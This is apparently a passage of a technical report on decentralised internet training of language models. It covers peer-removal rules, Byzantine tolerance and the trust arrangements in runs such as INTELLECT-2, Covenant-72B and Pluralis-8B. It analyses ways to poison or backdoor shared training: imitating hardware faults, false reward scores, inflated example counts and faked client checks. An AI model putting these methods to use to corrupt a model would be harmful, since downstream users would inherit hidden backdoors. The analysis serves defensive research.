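An operator could remove only peers that fail two tests. If the errors in the two tests are independent, this removes eight malicious peers and, on average, 0.1 honest ones. But a faulty card or a slow connection can make the same peer fail repeatedly. If 20 of the honest peers have a lasting problem and fail half their tests, the operator would also remove about five of them. Repeated tests can distinguish a lasting problem from bad luck, but they don't show whether the problem is deliberate.

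Testing more often also gives honest peers more chances to fail. After 100 tests, 63% of honest peers would have failed at least once. The operator can avoid losing them by letting old failures expire, as SENTINEL does with its violation counter. The next table shows how many rounds a peer lasts on average if it is tested once per round and its errors are independent.

| Rule for removal | Honest peer, fails 1% of tests | Honest peer with a bad link, fails 10% | Attacker that always cheats, fails 90% |
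|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Second failure, however long ago the first was | 200 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Two failures within three rounds | 5,100 | 63 | 2.2 |

Letting failures expire keeps a typical honest peer in the run about 25 times longer and barely delays removing an attacker that always cheats. An attacker that knows the rule would cheat only every third round. It would then stay until a false alarm fell close to one of its detected attempts. That takes about 150 rounds on average, which gives the attacker about 50 chances to cheat.

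### How Agora handles faults

Avraham and colleagues use the rule in the last row for connection failures in Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B. A peer has to leave if its attempts to average weights with the others fail in two of three rounds. The rule originally required two failures in a row, which would never remove a peer that failed every other time. The peer's own software enforces the rule and also shuts the peer down if it finds invalid numbers in its gradients. This works well for honest volunteers, but a malicious peer could disable both safeguards unless the admission system's software check prevented it.

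Agora also limits the harm a peer can do when it joins with old weights. For 400 steps, the newcomer receives averaged weights without training or affecting the average. This refreshes every weight, because the peers average a different 5% of the weights every 20 steps. For another 100 steps, it processes real text to update its optimiser's running averages, still without affecting the others' weights. The two phases take about seven hours at the run's usual speed, and Avraham and colleagues saw no significant spikes in the loss when peers completed them. Salpekar and colleagues use a similar method in a data centre, where a recovering group of GPUs contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. They estimate that letting the other groups continue during recovery would raise the share of time spent training on 100,000 GPUs from 44% to 80%.

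Late messages don't stop an averaging round in Agora. If a peer sends its weights too late, the others average without them. If a peer doesn't receive part of the result in time, it keeps its own values for those weights until a later round. Avraham and colleagues tested this by shutting down up to five simulated contributors while they were sending data, and found no noticeable effect on the other peers. When they shut down four of the machines that calculate the averages, some rounds were incomplete, but later rounds returned to normal.

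The researchers then tested how much failure training can tolerate by training a model of about a billion weights with 16 permanent workers per stage. They made some peers miss one round in five, others every second round and others every round. The loss fell noticeably more slowly while fewer than about 85% of the expected peers completed each round, and training recovered once the failing peers had gone. The 85% figure comes from a single run that mixed several kinds of failure, so the threshold could differ elsewhere. It also applies only to missing contributions, and a run that can do without 15% of its peers' updates could still fail if those peers sent false ones.

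The removal rule also forced some honest peers out of the run. In another test, Avraham and colleagues added 36 workers with a network delay of 80 milliseconds, the most that Pluralis-8B allowed, and seven of them had to leave after repeated failures.

### Missing results and false results

A system can plan for slow and malicious peers together, but a false result is harder to tolerate than a missing one. Suppose n peers repeat the same exact calculation, s of them don't answer and b give the same false answer. The correct answer wins a majority vote only if n − s − b is greater than b, so

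n ≥ s + 2b + 1.

Each false answer takes two extra peers to overcome, and each missing answer takes one. With Arun and colleagues' referee, a single honest answer is enough, so the requirement falls to n ≥ s + b + 1.

Robust averaging can tolerate more attackers if it leaves out silent peers instead of counting them as Byzantine. Krum tolerates at most 49 Byzantine peers among 101. If 30 peers are silent and the system counts them as Byzantine, it can tolerate only 19 attackers among the rest. If it leaves them out and runs Krum on the remaining 71, it can tolerate 34. To do this without a server, the peers need to agree on who missed the deadline.

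Leaving out late peers can give attackers more influence, because they can make sure they are always on time. If 20 of 100 peers are malicious and 30 honest ones miss the deadline, the attackers' share of the average rises from 20% to 29%. An attacker that can slow honest peers' connections, for instance by flooding them with traffic, could raise that share further.

### When it matters whether a peer meant it

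A peer's intent makes little difference within a single training step, because the other peers should leave out a false gradient whatever its cause. Intent matters more when they decide whether to let the peer back in. A volunteer with a faulty card could return after replacing it, and one whose software crashed may only need to restart. A permanent ban would lose both volunteers, but it may be the right response to an attacker.

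An operator can refuse to pay for unusable work without deciding who is to blame, and Gauntlet's penalties for late uploads apply whatever the reason for the delay. Taking a deposit as punishment for cheating is harder to justify, because the owner of a card with a silent fault may have had no warning.

If a system is lenient towards faulty peers, attackers have a reason to imitate faults. Real faults can be intermittent, distort the gradient by only a few per cent and leave the loss unchanged, so an attacker could keep its false gradients within the same limits. A validator that recomputes the gradients exactly might still be able to distinguish the two. A faulty chip is unlikely to push the model towards a particular behaviour, so the validator could look for errors that keep pointing in the same direction or that match another peer's errors. It could also check whether a few flipped bits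 would explain each error. An attacker that restricted itself to plausible bit flips would have much less control over what the model learned.

Without such evidence, forgiveness gives attackers more chances. If BTARD's peers forgave everyone's first false gradient, an honest machine with a single fault could stay, but an attacker in the 16-peer setting could expect to send about 53 false gradients before being banned, instead of 27.

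## Real runs with chosen participants

Most operators of large internet runs have dealt with malicious peers by choosing who takes part, as in the first three runs in the table. These operators still have to cope with distance, slow links and churn, but their runs are unlikely to face the attacks in the experiments described so far. In the fourth run, INTELLECT-2, outsiders could help, but only the operator's machines changed the weights.

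| Run | Parameters | Training data | Participants | Who could take part | Check on their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | 17 million | About 7 GB of Bengali text | 40 volunteers with 91 devices | People on an allowlist | None described |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 30 providers, up to 14 servers at a time | Sponsors on a private network | None described |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Amount not given | Number not given | Providers that the operator had screened | Planned |
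| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 285,000 maths and coding tasks | 18 named contributors | Anyone with suitable hardware | Spot checks on answers |

### Bengali volunteers on an allowlist

In 2021, Diskin and colleagues used Hivemind to train sahajBERT, a Bengali model that learns by filling in hidden words. They recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other volunteers, who used free cloud services or their own computers. Between 15 and 35 devices were usually active at once, and the organisers added 16 rented cloud processors. Training took eight days, 1.8 times as fast as on eight Nvidia V100 data-centre processors. The finished model sorted Bengali news stories with 92% accuracy, compared with 90% for XLM-R Large, a model with 560 million parameters.

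To join, volunteers posted their Hugging Face username in a chat channel, and a moderator added it to the allowlist. A central server then confirmed each volunteer's identity with Hugging Face and issued a temporary pass containing the username, the peer's public key and an expiry date. Peers attached this pass to every message, along with the time, the recipient's public key, a single-use random number and a signature. Recipients ignored any message that was too old or repeated a number, so eavesdroppers couldn't reuse other peers' messages.

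This system shows who sent a gradient, but Diskin and colleagues describe no check on whether the gradient is correct, so any volunteer on the list could have corrupted the average. The loss at each step was almost the same as in the run on eight V100s, so apparently nobody disrupted training. The vetting was light, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account and the launch message promised newcomers that someone would add them. It was probably enough because few people had a reason to sabotage a small Bengali model.

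The run also strained the system less than its designers had prepared for. With so few participants, serious network failures were rare, and averaging across everyone at once was a better choice than averaging in small groups, as the designers had planned.

### INTELLECT-1 across three continents

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger run by the company Prime Intellect, which lasted 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors, so these were data-centre machines, not household computers. The run began with four servers and grew to 14, in up to eight data centres.

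The servers used DiLoCo, exchanging pseudo-gradients after every 100 local steps, and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these changes cut traffic 400-fold compared with sending full gradients at every step. Each set of 100 local steps took 38 minutes. When all the servers were in the United States, the exchange took a median of 103 seconds, so the processors were computing 96% of the time. With servers in North America, Europe and Asia, the exchange took almost eight minutes, which reduced computing time to 83%.

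The finished model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Two Meta models trained on the same number of tokens in a data centre, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. These results show that the method produces a working model of this size, but we can't tell from them how much the long distances reduced quality, because the models also differed in their training data and design.

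Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the others dropped any server that was silent for six seconds. If a server failed during an exchange, the rest repeated the exchange without it. This worked for single departures, but when four of 12 servers disappeared at once, training became unstable and the operator restarted from a saved copy.

Newcomers caused longer delays. Jaghouar and colleagues first let each one download the weights while the others kept training, but saw small jumps in the newcomer's loss. They then paused the whole run for each download, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The pauses took little training time when a server joined every few days. But Pluralis-8B had about 17 joins a day, and a separate pause for each would have stopped training for 8 to 17 hours out of every 24. INTELLECT-1 is therefore good evidence that a run can tolerate occasional changes in membership,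 but weak evidence that it can tolerate the frequent changes of an open run.

The servers communicated over a virtual private network, which encrypts traffic and keeps out unauthorized machines. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no test of whether a participant's pseudo-gradient was correct. Their averaging method, a *ring all-reduce*, would also have made robust aggregation difficult. The servers form a circle, and each adds its own values to a running total before passing it on. Nobody sees the separate contributions, so nobody can take their median, and a dishonest server can change the total itself. The 8-bit format cuts off values more than six standard deviations from the mean, but this does not stop an attacker, because the sender calculates the mean and standard deviation from its own numbers.

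A newcomer also had to trust whichever server supplied its copy of the model. These choices were reasonable for a run among sponsors, but they meant the software could not safely admit strangers.

### Consilience and the plans for Psyche

Nous Research built Psyche to train models with methods derived from DeMo, using the Solana blockchain to coordinate participants. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a successful test with a 15-billion-parameter model. A larger run followed on Psyche's test network for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research calls this the largest distributed pretraining run up to that point, in both parameters and dataset size. The later Covenant-72B has more parameters. The company gives no token count, number of participants or failure rate there, so the run is hard to compare with INTELLECT-1.

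According to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company centrally screened the providers on Psyche's test network and intended to open the network later. Its descriptions of Psyche as open to anyone referred to that later stage. In its account of the Psyche architecture, the company also describes a gradual move from a "permissioned testnet" towards full decentralisation.

The comparison of peers' results was also still only planned. LambdaClass, which helped develop Psyche, wrote in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that the developers were still exploring how to measure similarity. Nous Research has published no figures on how often such checks ran during the Consilience run or whether they caught anyone.

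The blockchain gives all participants the same record of who has joined and which round is in progress, and no single participant can rewrite that record. Its consensus process can confirm that an update arrived but not that it is correct, because checking an update takes a calculation on the model's weights that the process does not perform.

### How much a successful vetted run proves

Suppose a run with vetted participants has a 2% chance of including someone who wants to ruin it. A design that always survives such an attack will finish every time, and one that never does will finish 98% of the time. One completed run therefore raises the odds that a design is the robust kind by a factor of only 1/0.98, or 1.02, and five raise them by a factor of 1.11. These figures apply only to attacks meant to disrupt the run, not to backdoors.

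Successful runs are also weak evidence about silent hardware faults. At Meta's rate of about one faulty device per thousand, the 112 processors INTELLECT-1 used at its largest size had an 11% chance of including a faulty one. Based on what Ma and colleagues found, the pretraining loss might not have revealed the fault.

Real runs do test whether training works over long distances, because peers exchange data between continents. If DiLoCo had not worked over slow links, INTELLECT-1 would have failed or spent most of its time waiting. The operator could also see how training responded each time a peer left or joined. One well-documented run is better evidence about slow links and changing membership than many simulations.

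An operator that chooses its participants could also use them to test its defences. It could save a copy of the model, ask a few trusted peers to send false updates for several hours, measure the damage and then return to the saved copy. The operator would lose a few hours of training, but the test would be as controlled as a laboratory experiment while using a large model and peers that are physically far apart. The published accounts of sahajBERT, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience mention no such test.

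### Outsiders who write answers but do not touch the weights

With reinforcement learning, a project can use strangers' computers without accepting gradients from them. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect did this over two weeks, starting from QwQ-32B, a fully trained model that was already good at reasoning. Outside workers downloaded the current weights and wrote answers to maths and coding problems. Trusted validators checked a sample of the answers. A trusted cluster then calculated the gradients and updated the model, so no outsider could falsify a gradient or an average.

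The outsiders' part took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training itself, but it needs much less memory. The weights take up 62 GB, whereas training a model of this size would need about 512 GB by Hugging Face's estimate. A worker using 24 GB gaming cards would still need at least three.

Relay servers controlled by the operator took 14 minutes on average to send new weights to all the workers. Workers compared a hash of their download with one from the training cluster to avoid using false or damaged weights. In the run with shorter answers, enough checked answers for the next update had arrived about 22 minutes after the weights did, roughly the time the cluster needed for one round of training. Meanwhile, the cluster kept training on answers generated with weights at least two rounds old. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even a delay of four rounds did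 not slow learning.

This division of labour depends on TOPLOC, a method for checking that a worker used the right model. While writing an answer, the worker records a compact fingerprint of the last layer's activations for every 32 tokens. A validator later runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than writing because the validator can process all the tokens at once, while the worker had to produce them one after another. TOPLOC tolerates rounding differences between graphics cards and slows the worker by only about 1%.

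The validators ran several further checks:

- A formula based on the worker's address and the round number selects the problems, so workers cannot pick easy ones.
- An answer must reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. This stops workers from saving effort by cutting answers short.
- The probabilities of the chosen tokens must match the model's normal pattern, which exposes answers written by a smaller model.
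- Files must have the right format, and the scores in them must lie within set limits.

If an answer file failed, the operator penalised the worker and removed it from the run.

The last check can miss false scores. Workers ran the tests on their own code and reported their own scores, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe only limiting the values, not recalculating them. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, an honest worker reports 16 zeros, and the cluster discards the group because it contains nothing to learn from. A malicious worker could report a 1 for one of them. Under the usual GRPO formula, that answer would get an advantage of about 3.9, and training would make the wrong answer more likely. For maths problems, a trusted machine could catch this with little computation by comparing each answer with the known solution. For coding problems, it would have to run strangers' code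 in a sealed environment.

The checks would also miss the attack that Blagoev and colleagues used to get past both of their own defences. In this attack, a participant submits only those of the model's own answers that show an unwanted habit.

None of the problems that Jaghouar and colleagues report involved malice. In preliminary tests, gradients grew until larger models collapsed, and an option for speeding up the software ruined the later stages of training. The team limited the size of each update and switched the option off. The final model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, scoring 78.8% against 76.6% on a 2024 maths competition, and it was slightly worse at following instructions. It also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length.

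The paper gives no figures for rejected files or removed workers, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to cheat. Few strangers may have taken part, even though the run was open to anyone. Of the 18 contributors the paper thanks by name or online handle, eight also appear in the acknowledgements for INTELLECT-1.

### What both companies did next

Prime Intellect continued to use outside computers to generate text. Its blog records the July 2025 release of SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of four million worked solutions that contributors generated. In August it launched a hub where outsiders contribute tasks for reinforcement learning. Contributed tasks shift the question of trust from calculations to content, because a faulty or malicious scoring program can teach a model the wrong behaviour even when every machine works correctly.

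The company's next large model, described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), has over 100 billion parameters. The announcement presents it as a product of large-scale reinforcement learning and does not emphasize global distribution, unlike the titles for the first two models. No headline on the company's blog between then and June 2026 announces another training run on contributors' machines. The posts cover research, partnerships and new products, such as a platform where customers can train their own models.

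Prime Intellect's business has grown quickly. *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (Silicon Valley Daily, 2026) reports a $130 million funding round, more than 6,000 customers and annualised revenue of over $100 million. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) describes using more than 2,000 AI agents to rewrite the company's coding tool. The agents worked in Prime Intellect's own sandboxes, isolated environments for running code.

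Nous Research stayed closer to its original plan, though with a different kind of training. After Consilience, it announced several parallel runs on Psyche. Some were to find the best data mix for future models, and one was to adapt a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. The result was Hermes 4.3, which Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes as the company's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche. The machines were in data centres and communicated over the internet.

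Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a model that also began with another company's, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Post-training needs far less computation than pretraining, so a small group of known providers can supply it. If outsiders took part, however, the public starting model would help an attacker prepare a backdoor in advance, as Ersoy and colleagues did.

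## Real runs open to anyone

Developers have published detailed accounts of three open pretraining runs: Templar-1B (2025), Covenant-72B (March 2026) and Pluralis-8B (July 2026). Strangers could join, so these runs depended on technical defences rather than on knowing the participants, as the vetted runs had. Each run still left a few tasks to a party that everyone else had to trust.

| | Templar-1B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
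|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 100–200 billion tokens (estimate) | About 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Hardware needed to join | No minimum | At least eight Nvidia B200 processors | One graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory |
| Peers whose work counted at any one time | The 15 with the best scores | Up to 20 | About 60 contributors and 44 of the operator's machines |
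| Reward | Tokens on the Bittensor blockchain | Tokens on the Bittensor blockchain | A score and ranking on a dashboard |

### Who took part

Lidin and colleagues let anyone register for Templar-1B, which ran for 20,000 rounds. A single Nvidia H100 could process more than the standard amount of text in each round. Covenant-72B was open only to people who could supply a much more expensive machine. *Covenant-72B* reports that at least 70 identities contributed to the model. It gives 70 as a minimum because an identity on Bittensor can pass to a new owner. But one person can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

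Pluralis-8B accepted cheaper hardware. Avraham and colleagues excluded almost all data-centre cards to show that Agora could work without them. Gaming cards were in 55% of the contributors' machines, but many of the contributors' machines were probably not household computers. Half had at least 504 GB of main memory, which is common in servers but very rare in gaming PCs. The L40S, the only data-centre card allowed, was in 22%.

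The run had room for only 60 contributors at a time. Computers at 612 IP addresses sent 3.33 million requests to join, and the operator's admission server accepted 695 of them. It refused most of the others because the run was full. About a third of the addresses got in at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

High turnover in a full run helps a patient attacker. Contributors left at a rate of about 28% a day, and newcomers took their places. If an attacker's machines had filled one vacancy in ten and never left, they would have held half of the 60 places after about 25 days. If they had filled every vacancy, they would have reached half in two and a half days. The attacker would have needed about 30 suitable graphics cards, unless it could fake the hardware checks.

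CrowdGPT, a smaller community project, has published *Crowd-v1* (2026) as a starting point for an open run. This language model has about 658 million parameters and was released with random weights so that participants can download the same file and train it together. The project provides checksums for the file and generated the weights from a public seed, so anyone can recreate them and compare. These measures protect only the untrained model. The model card describes no method for combining participants' updates or detecting false ones, so it offers no evidence about how the project would cope with malicious peers.

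### How the models compare with data-centre models

Lidin and colleagues compared Templar-1B with a model they trained themselves using the AdamW optimiser, with 15 peers and the standard amount of text per round. The scores were almost the same. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, Templar-1B scored 71.4% and the AdamW model 71.9%. On the easy science questions of ARC, Templar-1B scored 59.2% and the AdamW model 58.9%.

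The comparison is fair per round but perhaps not per token. The AdamW model trained on 120 billion tokens. Templar-1B's peers could process extra text to earn more, so Lidin and colleagues can only estimate that the run used between 100 and 200 billion. If it used 200 billion, it needed about 1.7 times as much text as the AdamW model for the same result.

Covenant-72B's developers had no equivalent model of their own and used two published ones, K2 from the LLM360 project and LLaMA-2-70B from Meta.

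| Test (accuracy, %) | Covenant-72B | K2, 65 billion parameters | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
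| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Training text (tokens) | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |

Covenant-72B was about as good as K2 overall and slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B, though it was trained on less text than either. The vetted runs did much worse on the same seven tests, but their models are also smaller. INTELLECT-1 averaged 57.7% and Consilience 49.0%, and Consilience did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers.

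Better data may explain part of Covenant-72B's result. Most of its text came from DCLM, a web collection from 2024, which did not exist when Meta trained LLaMA-2 in 2023. The last 14 billion training tokens also included instructions, code and maths. The scores show that an open run can match data-centre models of a similar size from a few years earlier, but not how much the distributed method lowers quality.

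Covenant AI, the company behind the run, later fine-tuned the model outside the open network for use in conversation. The chat model followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, scoring 64.7% on the IFEval test against 45.5% and 40.7%. It did worse than the K2 chat model on school maths problems, scoring 63.9% against 79.0%.

The comparison for Pluralis-8B isolates the effect of the network better. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a single cluster, using the same data and the same compression and averaging methods. Any difference in the loss should therefore come from slow, unreliable or changing machines. The reference model had a slightly lower loss, but they trained it for only 27,000 steps, so the remaining 33,000 steps of the open run have no comparison.

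Pluralis-8B ended with a loss of 2.41 after 60,000 training steps. Avraham and colleagues had planned the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, for 154,900 steps, and it was still at about 63% of its maximum when training stopped. Models usually improve further as the learning rate falls towards zero, so a longer run would probably have produced a better model. For each unit of rated computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model.

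### Who controlled Templar-1B and Covenant-72B

Gauntlet, the scoring system in both runs, relies on a validator. In Templar-1B, the Bittensor validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of updates to average and the copy of the model that newcomers started from. In Covenant-72B, a validator still scored the updates, chose up to 20 in each round and sent its choice to all the peers. The paper *Covenant-72B* does not specify who gave newcomers their copy of the model, or whether the size of the deposit still decided which validator was in charge.

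A dishonest validator could choose only updates from its accomplices. Others might notice, because anyone can download the same updates and score them. But Gauntlet tests a few random peers on random text, so two honest validators would also choose different updates, which would make dishonesty hard to prove.

Lidin and colleagues kept a single official copy of the model because, in an earlier version of their system, the validator's copy could differ slightly from the peers' copies. When an update scored badly, they could not easily tell whether the update was bad or the copies were too different. They say Bittensor could decentralise the remaining central tasks later. Bittensor already combines the scores of several validators to decide how much each peer earns, but this process did not protect the weights of Templar-1B.

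All updates also passed through cloud storage, which Cloudflare provided for Covenant-72B. Each peer uploaded its updates to its own storage space and published the key needed to read them. Volunteers did not have to open their routers to incoming connections, and the exchange was fast, taking only about 70 seconds after the 20 minutes of training in each round. However, the run would have stopped if Cloudflare had suffered an outage or closed the accounts.

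Covenant-72B's developers kept control of the data and the training schedule. They tokenized the text in advance and hosted the files that peers downloaded. When fewer peers took part than planned, they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 local steps to allow more time. Late in the run the loss stopped improving, and they reduced the size of the shared step from 1 to 0.65. Operators of data-centre runs make similar corrections, but in an open run every peer has to adopt them, so the peers must trust the developers' software as well as the validator.

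### How much of Pluralis-8B the operator ran

Pluralis, the company that built Agora, did much of the run's work itself. Its machines held the first and last of the seven stages, which contain 12 of the model's 32 layers as well as the parts that take in text and compute the loss. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages, alongside about 12 contributors, and did all the averaging on its own machines.

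Pluralis's 24 machines in the first and last stages had an average rated speed of 504 trillion operations per second. If its 20 machines in the middle stages had the same cards, the company supplied about 56% of the run's rated computing power. It also trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps, about 8% of the total. Avraham and colleagues call the run open and permissionless, but acknowledge that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

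Pluralis apparently also ran the trainers that feed text through the pipeline, normally 745 of them. Contributors therefore could not choose any training text, whereas Gauntlet lets peers add their own. The arrangement would also have suited SENTINEL, which uses trainers to check activations. Dolatabadi and Ajanthan worked on both SENTINEL and Agora, but Avraham and colleagues do not mention such a check when describing the run.

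Avraham and colleagues do not describe a robust averaging rule either. Agora averages the machines' weights in proportion to the number of examples each machine has processed, and each machine reports that number itself. In a stage with 16 machines, each would process about 2,560 examples between rounds of averaging. If one machine falsely reported a million, its weights would make up 96% of the average. It could then take control of the stage by sending weights that look normal. The operator could prevent this by comparing the reported numbers with the trainers' own records, but Avraham and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

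The next table lists the parties that peers had to trust in each run.

| Task | Templar-1B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting peers | Nobody; anyone could register | Nobody; anyone with the hardware could register | The operator's admission server |
| Choosing which updates count | The validator with the largest deposit | A validator | The operator's machines, which average whatever arrives in time |
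| Supplying the model to newcomers | The validator with the largest deposit | Not specified | The operator, through cloud storage |
| Carrying updates between peers | A cloud storage provider | Cloudflare | The operator's averaging machines |
| Supplying the training text | Public dataset, plus any text a peer added | The developers, plus any text a peer added | The operator's trainers |
| Running the first and last layers | Every peer | Every peer | The operator |

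### Checking software on a stranger's machine

A contributor to Pluralis-8B could falsify its reports or weights only by changing the client, the program that connects its machine to the run. Pluralis tries to prevent this with the *Authorizer*, its admission server. The Authorizer tests each newcomer's hardware and connection and verifies that the client is unmodified. It then issues a short-lived signed pass, much like those in the sahajBERT run, and the operator can exclude a machine by refusing to renew its pass.

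Avraham and colleagues do not explain how the Authorizer verifies the client, but any check that relies on software alone is weak because the machine's owner controls everything the software reads and sends. If the server asks for a hash of the client's files, an attacker can keep an untouched copy, send its hash and run an altered version. The server could include a new random number in each request to prevent the reuse of old answers, but the attacker would calculate the new answer from the untouched copy. The attacker could also leave the client unchanged and alter the software underneath, such as the library that performs the calculations on the graphics card.

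Some data-centre processors can provide stronger evidence by signing a statement about which software the machine has loaded, using a secret key that the owner cannot easily extract. Avraham and colleagues do not describe requiring such hardware. Requiring it would probably have excluded many of the consumer machines the run was meant to use.

Once a machine has joined, the operator sees only the statistics it sends and the entries it writes in the shared hash table, and an altered client could falsify both. A monitoring program catches some false entries by accepting loss reports only if they carry a trainer's signature, and by raising an alert if a machine serves a stage that the Authorizer did not assign to it.

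The client check is useful against outdated versions, accidental changes and careless tinkering. It would delay a skilled attacker but is unlikely to stop one, so it cannot replace checks on the results a machine sends.

The Authorizer's placement of peers is harder to evade. In SWARM, an attacker could gather its machines in one stage to form a majority there. The Authorizer sends each newcomer to the stage that needs help most, and contributors were spread almost evenly over the five middle stages throughout the run. An attacker could still leave and reapply until it got the stage it wanted, but it would often wait hours for each new attempt.

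### What misbehaviour the operators saw

The published accounts of these runs do not list attacks or bans, so the evidence about real misbehaviour is mostly indirect. The most useful numbers come from Covenant-72B, where an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator used updates from 16.9. In an average round it left out seven or eight updates although it had room for three more, which suggests that it rejected many of them as unfit. *Covenant-72B* gives failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons but does not provide separate figures for them, so it is unclear how many of the rejected peers were trying to cheat.

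Lidin and colleagues describe copied updates and duplicate registrations as problems an open system has to solve, but they do not report how often either occurred in Templar-1B. They observed that rescaling the updates reduced the influence of Byzantine peers, so some peers evidently sent harmful or faulty updates. The clearest known attack on the Templar system is the Christmas Day attack with oversized pseudo-gradients.

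Payment may also have changed how honest peers trained. Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the AdamW model's in the first half of the run, but their final scores were about equal. Lidin and colleagues suggest that peers processed more text or chose settings that lowered the loss immediately. The update with the largest immediate benefit is not always the best one for later training, so paying for immediate improvement could reward peers for making the finished model slightly worse.

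In Pluralis-8B, the Authorizer refused some modified clients. Avraham and colleagues group them with outdated clients, unreachable machines and invalid access codes, and the whole group made up less than 0.5% of refusals. Another 10.5% were malformed requests, which could come from badly written scripts as easily as from attackers. Neither figure includes modified clients that passed the check.

The most disruptive event in that run came around step 40,000, when a large group of contributors left at the same moment and the loss rose briefly. It recovered within a few thousand steps, which would take a day or two at the run's usual speed. The departure may have been innocent. Avraham and colleagues mention a provider's outage, a network fault and one owner's decision to withdraw as possible causes. An attacker with many machines could cause the same disturbance on purpose, so the recovery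 is some evidence that the run could survive one such attack, though not that it could survive a series of them.

### Why finishing well is not proof against a determined attacker

The people most likely to cheat in Templar-1B and Covenant-72B wanted to earn tokens. They could save work by copying updates, but they also had a reason to keep the run going, because they would earn nothing more if it collapsed. A saboteur has no such reason, and would accept months of unpaid or honest work to submit one damaging update. A run can therefore cope with many freeloaders without ever having been attacked by a saboteur.

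A run's success is also hard to interpret without a record of attempted attacks. Suppose each serious attack on a system has a 10% chance of working. Ten independent attacks would all fail 35% of the time, so even ten documented failures would be weak evidence that the system is safe. An attacker who could try 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Nobody has published even the number of attempted attacks on Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B, and it could be zero.

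The reward for an attack matters too. A backdoor is valuable only if people use the model for something important, and Covenant-72B was comparable to a model that Meta had released for free in 2023. An open run that produced one of the best available models would attract attackers with more money and skill, and defences that had protected a less valuable model might not be enough.

Covenant-72B's good test scores and Pluralis-8B's smooth training run are also little evidence that either model is free of backdoors. A backdoor in Covenant-72B could have survived Covenant AI's later fine-tuning, as one did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

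Researchers could learn more from runs like Covenant-72B if the developers kept every update. At about 11.8 million tokens per update, the run used roughly 93,000 updates, which would take up about 185 terabytes. Outsiders could then repeat the averaging, check the validator's choices and measure the effect of each update on fresh text. If someone later found a trigger in the model, they could also trace which peers had strengthened the response to it. But the records would be of little help in finding a trigger that nobody suspected.

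## Estimates of who could train capable models this way

The largest published open run used about 0.5% of the computation that Anthropic gives as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. Whether volunteers could close that gap depends on network speed, memory, money, training text, recruitment and how well a run tolerates malicious peers. Two detailed estimates cover most of these factors, but neither quantifies the effect of malicious peers.

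### How far open runs are from the frontier

Researchers usually estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model as

C = 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights, so its 1.1 trillion tokens took 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion operations, or about 4.8 × 10²³.

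| Run | Operations | A run of 10²⁶ is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 0.7–1.4 × 10²¹ | 70,000–140,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 3,900 |
| INTELLECT-1 (vetted) | 6.0 × 10²² | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 210 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta's data centres, 2023) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 120 |

The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than this (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

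The strongest models may have used more compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with about 10²⁷ operations. If he is right, they used about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

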